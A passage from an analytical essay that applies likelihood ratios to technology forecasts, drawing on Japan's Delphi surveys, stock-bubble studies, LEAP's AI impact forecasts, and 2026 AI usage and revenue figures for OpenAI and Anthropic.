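For a prediction that a technology will succeed, that ratio is:

chance of the prediction if the technology will succeed ÷ chance of the prediction if it will fail

Suppose a magazine runs an excited cover story on every new technology. The chance of a cover story is then 100 percent both for technologies that change the world and for those that fail. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so a new cover story doesn't affect the odds that a technology will succeed. A critic who calls every new technology hype is equally uninformative, however many failures the critic claims to have foreseen.

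A more selective magazine might put 60 percent of future successes and 20 percent of future failures on its cover, a likelihood ratio of 3. If one technology in five succeeds, the prior odds of success are 1:4. A cover story raises them to 3:4, a probability of 43 percent.

If an investor praises almost every technology, a lack of praise is stronger evidence than praise. Suppose the investor praises 95 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of only 95/90, or about 1.06, so it barely raises the odds of success. The investor doesn't praise the other 5 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, so a lack of praise has a ratio of 5/10, which halves the odds.

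A source's realization rate is a different number, because it also depends on how hard the predictions were. Suppose a trade paper writes only about products close to launch, and 70 percent of such products succeed. If its writers picked among them at random, 70 percent of their predictions would still come true. The choosier magazine has much better judgment but a rate of only 43 percent. The 5 percent rate for medical promises is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nobody tracked the research that came without a promise, so we can't tell whether research with a promise was more likely to succeed.

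If a source's record covers similar predictions, a forecaster can use its rate as the starting probability. If not, the forecaster can convert a general base rate to odds and multiply them by the source's likelihood ratio. Doing both would count the base rate twice, since the magazine's 43 percent already includes the one-in-five base rate.

### Japan's experts, graded 20 years later

Japan has an unusually long record of predictions by expert panels. Every five years since 1971, it has surveyed experts on what science and technology will achieve over the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers before the second round. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports how the predictions turned out for the first five surveys,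 from 1971 to 1992, which each covered between 644 and 1,149 topics. For the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve panels of experts graded the old topics as fully realized, partly realized or not realized, and judged about 70 percent to be at least partly realized.

That is far above the 5 percent for medical promises, and it matches the top of the range that Gartner's charts allow. But most of the 70 percent had come true only in part. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, a Japanese analysis, gives the results about 20 years after each survey:

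| Survey | Graded in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

On average across the five surveys, 72 percent of topics had come true at least partly, including 19 percent that had come true fully. Someone who had treated every topic as certain should have applied a discount of 28 percent if partial success counts, or 81 percent if only full success does.

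Japan's later surveys included harder questions, so the drop in full realization from 28 to 10 percent doesn't prove that the experts got worse at forecasting. Topics that the experts expected fairly soon fell from 24 percent of the first survey to 2 percent of the fifth. The share of topics about widespread adoption rose from 19 to 27 percent, and graders often rated these partly realized because adoption depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. Yokoo adds that the share of topics fully realized rises over time, but most of the roughly 30 percent that had not come true at all stay unrealized.

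A prediction can be graded as partly realized when very little of it has happened. The 1992 panel expected AI that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017, and the graders marked it partly realized in 2009. They gave the same grade to space tourism around the earth, when only a few very rich people had paid for a trip to orbit. By that standard, almost any prediction about AI has already partly come true.

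Success also varied by field. Health, life science, security and the environment did well, and information technology had a high share of full successes, while transport and energy did badly. Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle overall, but cost mattered about as much in energy, transport and construction. The implications for AI are mixed, because it is information technology but needs a great deal of construction and electricity.

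In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30 percent of the unrealized topics failed because a different technology took over. The 1992 panel expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a way of sending data over telephone lines, by 2004. People did get a worldwide data network, but it used a different technology. The prediction was wrong by a strict standard, but anyone who planned for its social effects would have been roughly right. Something similar could happen to a forecast about AI if another design replaced today's language models.

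The graders did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, so the 70 percent figure does not measure how accurate the dates were. Later surveys pushed some dates back. In 1977, experts expected that techniques to stop cancer from spreading would exist by 1993, but experts in the 2009 survey still did not expect an effective drug until 2023. Other dates were much too late. In a survey taken just before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. In life science, the 1992 panel expected 46 topics to come true after 2010, but 29 of them had done so at least partly by the end of 2009.

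Yokoo attributes misses like Dolly to the surveys' method of reporting the median answer, which hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. This weakness matters most for claim (c), since an industrial revolution would break with the trend.

The surveys also measured whether a technology had arrived rather than how much it changed society. Washida and Yahata (2020) point out in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* that a Delphi topic generally counts as realized once a company or laboratory has introduced the technology, however few people use it. They cite a separate 1991 government forecast that Japan's personal mobile market would be worth about $2 billion in 2000 if there was a breakthrough. It had already reached about $10 billion in 1999. A Delphi grader would have counted the arrival of mobile phones as a success, even though the forecast underestimated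 their market about fivefold.

So the 70 percent is closest to a rate for the claim that a technology will exist in some form, which is even weaker than claim (a), lasting and widespread use. Washida and Yahata asked 262 members of the Japanese public to grade scenarios about society itself, and the better of two forecasting methods scored a little over 40 percent. Comparing that score with the 70 percent is weak evidence, because they left out several government scenarios that looked too futuristic.

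We can't calculate a proper likelihood ratio for the Delphi panels because nobody tracked the ideas they considered and left out. However, the dates they forecast provide a partial test. Across all fields, about 70 percent of all topics had come true by the time the forecasts were graded, compared with 20 to 30 percent of the topics the panels had expected to come true after that. The experts could therefore tell near prospects from distant ones, unlike the magazine that praises everything.

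### What a stock bubble reveals about a technology

Investors risk money on their predictions, which ought to make them more careful than magazine editors. People often cite stock market bubbles as proof that investors aren't more careful, and then treat a bubble as a sign that the technology itself will disappoint.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) tested this connection on 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It looked for a rapid rise and later fall in the share prices of the companies that sold each innovation, and found this pattern for 37 of the 51 (73 percent). The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those more visible to the public. They were also larger for innovations that helped other industries grow, as smartphones did for apps, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of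 stock market activity* (2018).

The shares still beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. People who bought near the top lost heavily, but the innovation had added value to the company. A bubble means that investors paid too much, which they can do whether or not the technology works.

Sorescu and her colleagues chose innovations that had already proved important, so their 73 percent is the chance of a bubble if a technology succeeds, not a realization rate. To judge what a bubble implies about success, we would have to divide that figure by the share of failed technologies that had bubbles, which nobody seems to have studied. Even without that share, the 73 percent limits how much a bubble should lower our estimate. If every failed technology had a bubble, the resulting likelihood ratio would be 0.73, and news of a bubble would lower a 20 percent probability of success to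 15 percent. If only half of the failures had one, the ratio would be 1.45, and the same news would raise the probability to 27 percent.

The second large study has the same selection. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, examined 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, then checked their theory on 30 more recent ones. Their aim was to explain why some important technologies produce bubbles and others don't. They found four things that make a bubble more likely:

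- Nobody knows which companies will profit, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on the new technology.
- A persuasive story leads many people to the same belief about the future.
- Many of the investors are novices.

The online toy shop eToys had all four. In February 2000 the market valued it at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us. Toys "R" Us sold as much in one day as eToys had in all of 1999. The story was that an internet company should get big first and worry about profit later. eToys closed in March 2001, though people now buy toys online.

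Goldfarb and Kirsch's best evidence comes from one invention in two cities. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and similar ones, the shares rarely changed hands, and no bubble followed. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies that planned to use Brush's system, and they had two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and prices fell sharply that May. Both cities had the same lamps, so the London bubble was evidence about the stock exchange and its customers. Some other inventions, including the laser and polyester, never had a boom and bust.

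Bubbles can change what happens next, though. After the London crash, Parliament passed a restrictive lighting law with the gas companies' support, and the city stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had electric light. Bubbles can also help, according to the economist Randall Morck. Societies tend to invest too little in innovation, so the extra investment in a new technology during a mania may benefit the economy even if the investors lose money.

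### What AI share prices can add

Goldfarb saw a bubble forming in machine learning as early as 2019. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, he said self-driving cars had attracted huge investment because their promoters called them inevitable. He also thought Tesla was overvalued. The economist Jason Furman had thought the same in April 2017, but says the shares have risen about 2,000 percent since. Furman now doubts his ability to spot a bubble, and says no later crash could make his 2017 call correct.

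In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" because spending had run so far ahead of plausible earnings. He also said that AI would probably raise productivity significantly and might even be transformational. These opinions are compatible, since the first is about share prices and the second is about what the technology will do.

AI clearly meets some of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions. It has a powerful story, and nobody knows who will profit. Furman notes that customers can easily switch chatbots, which was much less true of social networks. It is less clear whether novices are investing. Krugman remembers bars showing financial news in the late 1990s and sees no such popular craze now, and established companies are doing much of the spending. Goldfarb and Kirsch reserve the word "bubble" for episodes with an influx of novices, so if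 Krugman is right, a crash in AI shares would be an ordinary boom and bust by their definition.

Many investors doubt the forecasts that high AI stock prices imply. *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?* (Connecticut Public, October 2025) cited a Bank of America survey in which more than half of fund managers thought AI stocks were in a bubble.

Investors can value AI companies highly even if they think claim (c) is probably false. A company can be worth $1 trillion because investors see a 5 percent chance that it will be worth $20 trillion and expect it to be worth nothing otherwise. Furman argues that a modest chance of an enormous outcome is enough to justify Anthropic's valuation.

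Uncertainty alone can also raise a price. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors require a 10 percent return. If they expect the payment to grow by 5 percent a year, the share is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $20. If they think growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent, it is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25, even though average expected growth is still 5 percent. If they then learn that growth will be 5 percent, the price will fall by 36 percent without any bad news about the technology. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) describes models by the finance scholars Pastor and Veronesi in which prices follow a similar path. The models imply that AI companies' valuations will fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

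AI shares fell in late 2026 for reasons that have different implications. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 dropped 4.4 percent in early November after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. Such limits could slow AI itself. *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026) stresses competition from cheap Chinese models, which would hurt the leading companies' profits but help AI spread. Shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell nearly 8 percent on December 4. *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (Inquisitr, 2026) links the fall to reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets and that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, neither of which concerned what AI can do.

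Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, does expect the technology itself to cause the bust. He argues that AI's effect on productivity will be disappointing, so the boom would fail even without rising costs, a price war or a credit crisis. If he is right, claim (b), measurable effects on productivity, is doubtful. But we would test that by measuring productivity, and a fall in share prices would add little evidence.

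*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as private AI developers and speculative data centers. It cites earlier research in which a steep rise in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but didn't necessarily lower average returns. A forecaster who knows only that AI shares have soared or crashed should barely change their prior estimate of AI's impact.

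### Why press coverage has no usable rate

Nobody seems to have scored a systematic sample of press predictions about technology. Doing so would take a search like the one behind the 101 medical promises. Collections of embarrassing old headlines can't replace such a sample, because their compilers looked for failures.

Goldfarb and Kirsch offer some indirect evidence on how the press chooses its subjects. They read old newspapers to learn what the public had heard about each innovation, and noticed that some technologies make better stories. Human flight was easier to write about than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. The Nipkow disk of 1885, essential to the later development of television, did little to excite the public. Coverage could also depend on local readers. American journalists wrote about the magic of electric light, while British ones added advice about the chance to invest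 in it.

If media coverage depends mainly on how easy a technology is to demonstrate, the likelihood ratio for heavy coverage is probably close to 1. Chatbots are so easy to demonstrate that AI would have received heavy coverage whatever its eventual impact. This judgment about the press isn't based on a count of cases.

### What LEAP expects of AI by 2040

LEAP, the panel whose short-range forecasts Todd scored, has also predicted AI's overall effect on society. In spring 2026 it used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, for the century, agriculture at level 9, for the millennium, and the rise of humans at level 10, for the epoch. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for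 where AI will stand in 2040:

| Level reached by 2040 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |
| 8 or higher | 70% | 65.5% |
| 9 or higher | 35% | 31.5% |

Level 8 best matches claim (b), since electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, though the scale ranks social impact and doesn't require productivity gains. Level 9 best matches claim (c). On that reading, experts gave about a one-in-three chance that AI will be transformative within 14 years. That is far below what some company leaders say, but still very high for an event that has happened perhaps twice.

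The experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates in the nine months since they first answered. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals changed little, though 15 percent of participants went up by more than one level and 11 percent went down by as much.

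The averages hide a lot of disagreement. In the panel's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average can also be well above the typical answer if a minority gives very high probabilities.

The panel was more cautious about when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The strict definition requires a commercial AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20 percent by 2039, well below the 35 percent for level 9 or higher a year later.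 Some experts may think that AI could rival agriculture without passing this test. The gap may also come from comparing an average with a median, or from experts answering the two questions inconsistently.

Such questions need careful wording. In an earlier survey, the Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23 percent. Its report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the Institute had not asked for a probability, and the Institute changed the text. The two figures can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would say "rapid" and 77 percent "slow", the average answer would be 23 percent, but they would all expect most of the panel to say "slow".

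Conditional forecasts are also easy to misquote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a 10-year jump in life expectancy, but only as something that might follow if AI progress is rapid. A large impact is not necessarily good, and 68 percent of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

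The panel's 35 percent is closer to a final probability than to a prior, because the panelists already knew about past hype and about AI's users, revenue and test scores up to that spring. Lowering the figure for the record of heralded technologies, or raising it for AI's revenue, would count evidence twice, since the panelists had presumably already used it.

A forecaster can adjust for things the panel didn't know or has tended to get wrong. In the panel's first surveys, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026. Todd's scores also suggest that the panel has been too cautious about capabilities, but no forecast on the impact scale will resolve for years.

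### Interviews, filings and outside assessments

The same person can be more or less reliable as a source depending on the consequences they would face for a false statement. Toby Lenk, the chief executive of eToys, proudly said that the company was losing money fast on purpose to build its brand. He called himself "a grizzled veteran", although he had no retail experience. Such confidence helps a company raise money whether or not the prediction is true, so an enthusiastic interview has a ratio close to 1.

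Goldfarb recalled the head of Waymo, a self-driving car company, admitting that such cars might never work in all conditions. An executive has little reason to say that if it's false, so the remark was good evidence that the problem was hard at the time. It was weaker evidence that the cars would never work in all conditions, because that was still a prediction.

We can't judge forecasts by incentives alone, because insiders also know more. Company leaders had the most to gain from optimism about AI, yet in Todd's comparison their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, and more accurate than those of most outsiders. A forecaster who ignored them because of their motives would have done worse than one who moved their predicted dates back a little.

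Securities filings are more reliable about the past than about the future. A company that misstates its sales risks lawsuits and penalties, so a reported sale almost certainly took place. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion for a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centers, as Wang and Chen note. That is excellent evidence that customers are buying AI chips, but not that they will earn the money back. Statements about the future in the same documents deserve less trust because they usually come with warnings that limit the company's liability. The lists of risks aren't very informative either, because lawyers include almost anything that could go wrong, however unlikely.

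Independent assessors may have a method or reputation to defend, even though they don't profit directly if a technology succeeds. Washida and Yahata set out to test horizon scanning, a forecasting method that one of them used in his own work. In November 2014 he had collected four warning signs about disease, including infected mosquitoes and tuberculosis in Japanese slums. They present these as a forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone could find similar signs in most years, whether or not a pandemic followed, so they were poor evidence that one was coming. The Delphi grades raise a milder version of this concern, because the institute that ran the later surveys also organized the grading.

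Bernstein told Krugman that he had sold some of his AI-related holdings, which fits his view and would cost him returns if he was wrong. Furman told Krugman that he owns a global stock fund, and said this implied he didn't see a bubble. His fund is weaker evidence than Bernstein's sale, since many economists hold such funds whatever they think of AI.

### When several sources are really one

Ten people who agree are much better evidence than one if they reached their views separately. Suppose four magazines each put 60 percent of the technologies that succeed and 20 percent of those that fail on the cover, so that one cover has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all four feature the same technology, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 if they chose independently, but still 3 if the last three copied the first.

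Most real cases are somewhere in between. Say that each later magazine has a chance c of simply copying the first and otherwise decides for itself. Once the first cover has appeared, each later one multiplies the odds by:

(c + (1 − c) × 0.6) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

| Chance that a later magazine copies | Combined ratio of four covers | Probability of success, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 95% |
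| 50% | 7.1 | 64% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 46% |
| 100% | 3 | 43% |

Even a 50 percent chance of copying removes most of the extra evidence. Anyone who counts the four covers separately will be almost certain that the technology will succeed, when its chances are only slightly better than even.

Copying is easy to miss when it involves different kinds of sources. The Wall Street Journal relied on unnamed people for its December report about OpenAI's revenue targets, and Inquisitr then repeated the report in a story about the fall in Nvidia's shares. The newspaper report, the second article and the market's reaction may all depend on what the same few people told one reporter, so they may not be three independent signs of trouble.

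Booms produce the same pattern on a larger scale. In the 1990s, founders, analysts and investors repeated the advice to get big fast. Goldfarb and Kirsch recommend asking whether people in a market are relying on one another for proof that they are right. Sorescu and her colleagues found larger bubbles around more visible innovations, so heavy press coverage and investor enthusiasm often occur together. Someone who has already counted one should give the other very little extra weight.

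In a Delphi survey, an expert panel usually agrees more closely in the second round than in the first because some members move toward the majority after seeing its answers. The narrower range looks like greater certainty, even though the experts may not have learned anything about the technology. The surveys also asked repeatedly when the spread of cancer would be stopped, so a critic who counts each missed date as a separate failure is counting one hard problem several times.

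LEAP's experts and superforecasters give almost identical probabilities for 2040, but they may not have reached them independently. The gap between the two groups' average levels fell from 0.36 in the first survey to 0.17 nine months later, and the Institute had published the first results in between. The superforecasters may have moved because AI improved or because they had read what the experts thought. If they moved because of the experts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a second independent opinion. One way to find out would be to ask a new group who hadn't seen the earlier answers.

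## How much usage and revenue tell us

Unlike forecasts about AI, which depend on the forecaster's judgment, user and sales figures record what has already happened. How much they should change our estimate still depends on a likelihood ratio, so we need to know how often technologies that later disappointed people had similar figures at the same stage.

### A billion users

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, and by late September OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people alive. Other products took these times to reach a billion:

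| Product | Months from launch to a billion users | Users counted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 20 | Monthly |
| Google Gemini | about 41 | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | about 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | 49 | Monthly |
| Instagram | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | 103 | Monthly |

Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that OpenAI had aimed for ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT missed that target but still got there almost five years faster than Facebook.

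Meta AI's first place shows that a high user count can mean little. Meta built the assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, so people could become users without seeking it out. Google similarly reported 540 million monthly users for its social network Google+ in 2013, including people who used Google+ features on its other services. In 2018 Google admitted that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version the next year. Google's figure for Gemini may also be too high. In May 2026 it announced 900 million monthly users, while the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

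People have also rushed to products by choice that went on to have little effect. They downloaded the game Pokémon Go about 500 million times within two months of its 2016 release, but it had lost millions of daily players before the end of that summer. Threads, the social app that started at least as fast as ChatGPT, is another example. A fast start is therefore weak evidence even for claim (a), lasting and widespread use.

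Keeping a billion users is much stronger evidence for (a), but it does little to support claim (b), that AI is a general-purpose technology with measurable effects on productivity. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all kept their billion users, and economists don't usually credit any of them with raising productivity. Electricity and the telephone raised it far more, though they spread far more slowly. How fast people adopt a product seems to depend mostly on how cheap it is to try.

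### Trying AI and relying on it

Surveys can separate people who have tried AI from people who use it all the time. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports the results of Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees about AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which also estimates how much working time involves AI. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked adults in general how many days a week they use AI, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

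| Measure, United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at all (Gallup) | 50% | February 2026 |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 28% | February 2026 |
| Employees who use it every day (Gallup) | 13% | February 2026 |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for work (tracker) | 45.2% | May 2026 |
| Work hours that involve generative AI (tracker) | 6.3% | May 2026 |
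| Adults who use AI at least six days a week (Epoch AI and Ipsos) | 19% | August 2026 |

The 50 percent and 6.3 percent figures are both fair, though the first can be quoted to make AI look important and the second to make it look trivial. If AI users work about the same hours as everyone else, then 6.3 percent of all work hours is 14 percent of theirs, or five to six hours in a 40-hour week. That is too much to be explained by curiosity alone, but it leaves most of the week unchanged. The tracker estimates the time saved at 2.2 percent of all work hours.

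The trend in usage is more informative than its level. When a fad passes, regular use falls first, while the number of people who have ever tried the product stays high. Regular use of AI is still rising nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, which is rare for a fad. The share of adults who use AI at least six days a week more than doubled in five months, from 8 percent in March 2026. A jump that large in a single poll may be partly noise. But the tracker's figure for use at work also rose, from 40.7 percent in November 2025, and The FRED Blog, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows use, hours and time saved all rising steadily.

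Paying for a product is a stricter test of whether people value it than using it. In December 2026 OpenAI said that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in twelve, were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. In February OpenAI had claimed 900 million users, 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If it counted in the same way both times, paying users rose by about 70 percent while total users rose by a third. The users who don't pay may value ChatGPT highly or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from their use of a free product.

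### Use inside companies

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. By early October 2026 the figure was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Business use of AI rose a little under fourfold, if the Bureau's old and new survey questions track the same trend. The unadjusted figures show an almost sevenfold rise, partly because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, which immediately raised the reported share to 17.3 percent. Use grew by a factor of about 2.7 under the old question and 1.4 under the new one, and multiplying the two gives the lower estimate.

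*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows how easily people can misread this survey. In September 2025, a widely shared chart seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, with use falling from about 14 to 12 percent. Under the new question, use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Since October 19, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order, which may cause another break in the data.

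Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence for (b), because a company can count as an AI user long before AI makes any difference to it.

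### What customers are paying

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the best revenue figures for any AI developer. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and estimates. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports 50 percent growth from then to the third quarter, which implies about $10 billion.

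| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Some slowing is inevitable as a company grows, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with nearly $7 billion. Even so, growing 47 percent every quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Its run rate then rose by about $10 billion in October alone, so the slowdown may have been brief, or October may have been unusually good.

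OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November 2026 was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It was also below the roughly $61 billion it would have reached at its earlier pace of growth. Epoch AI found that it grew 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, when it reached $13 billion.

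Yet $50 billion is far more than most forecasters expected not long ago. In May 2025, FutureSearch (2025) predicted that OpenAI would reach $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80 percent range of $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion about a year early.

OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is mainly evidence about OpenAI. Forlini attributes it partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and describes strong competition from Anthropic and Google. The two companies' latest run rates total about $131 billion, up from $105 billion in August, so customers were still spending more on AI overall.

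You and Bye offer two explanations for this year's growth. AI coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off one large burst of sales, much as ChatGPT did in 2023, and growth will then slow. Or each new level of ability may open another market, in which case growth could continue for years. Both explanations predict the sales so far, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

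### What OpenAI still needs

OpenAI's forecast of $145 billion in 2029 once required growth of 108 percent a year. To find what it requires now, we can treat revenue for the whole of 2029 as roughly the run rate in the middle of that year, which is 2.6 years after the end of November 2026:

required yearly growth = (145 / 50)^(1/2.6) − 1 ≈ 51 percent

Yearly revenue gives a somewhat higher growth rate. If the fourth quarter brings in about $12.5 billion, OpenAI's 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion, and reaching $145 billion in 2029 would take growth of 61 percent a year. OpenAI has since raised its 2030 revenue forecast by 40 percent, from the $200 billion it had forecast a few months before (Ghaffary 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*).

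Mauboussin and Callahan's starting probability of less than 0.1 percent applied to OpenAI when it had $3.7 billion in sales and five years of growth still to achieve. Growing 108 percent a year would have brought OpenAI to $16 billion in 2026, and its sales will probably be more than twice that. Using the original figure as today's probability would ignore two years of results.

Those two years don't refute the historical record, however, since we are looking at OpenAI because it grew so fast. Among thousands of companies, a few will have two years of very fast growth even if none can keep it up for five. In 2021, Moderna would also have looked like proof that the old rates no longer applied, because its COVID-19 vaccine had raised its sales from under $1 billion in 2020 to more than $18 billion. By 2024, its sales had fallen to about $3 billion.

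Still, one year of very fast growth can greatly raise a five-year average. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If it stayed flat for the next four years, its growth would average 65 percent a year over the five years, which almost no company in Mauboussin and Callahan's sample of smaller firms matched. But Anthropic would have to keep its customers, and they can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

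### A closer comparison, with only four companies

Most companies in the large sample never grew as fast as OpenAI, so they may be a poor guide to its future revenue. Epoch AI looked for closer matches and found four US companies that had gone from under $1 billion in revenue to over $10 billion within three years, of which only Google went on to reach $100 billion.

One success in four is 25 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent. Google also took ten years, much longer than OpenAI plans to. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, describing Epoch AI's research, reports that only seven US companies in the past fifty years had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within ten years. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, each took seven years.

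A tenfold rise in seven years works out to 39 percent a year. If OpenAI matched that rate from now on, it would take in about $117 billion in 2029 and miss its target by a fifth. To reach the target, it now needs to grow only somewhat faster than the record holders did, though for less time and from a larger starting point.

None of the four companies reached $145 billion as quickly as OpenAI intends to, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/6, or 17 percent. Reaching that probability from the earlier 0.045 percent would take a likelihood ratio of about 450. The smaller class avoids that calculation because it already accounts for OpenAI's early growth, so only what happened after the first $10 billion counts as new evidence. Most of that evidence is favorable, since OpenAI's run rate has passed $40 billion, a level of sales that Moderna and Cheniere Energy, a natural gas exporter, have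 yet to reach. The flat autumn is unfavorable. A probability of 15 to 35 percent seems reasonable, but this is a judgment, and four companies are too few for a more exact estimate.

### How accounting changes the figures

Run rates are less reliable than they look. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, but its run rate a month later was $81 billion. Some of the difference is real growth, but nobody outside the company has verified the run rate. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. In October, AI stocks fell on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI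 stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

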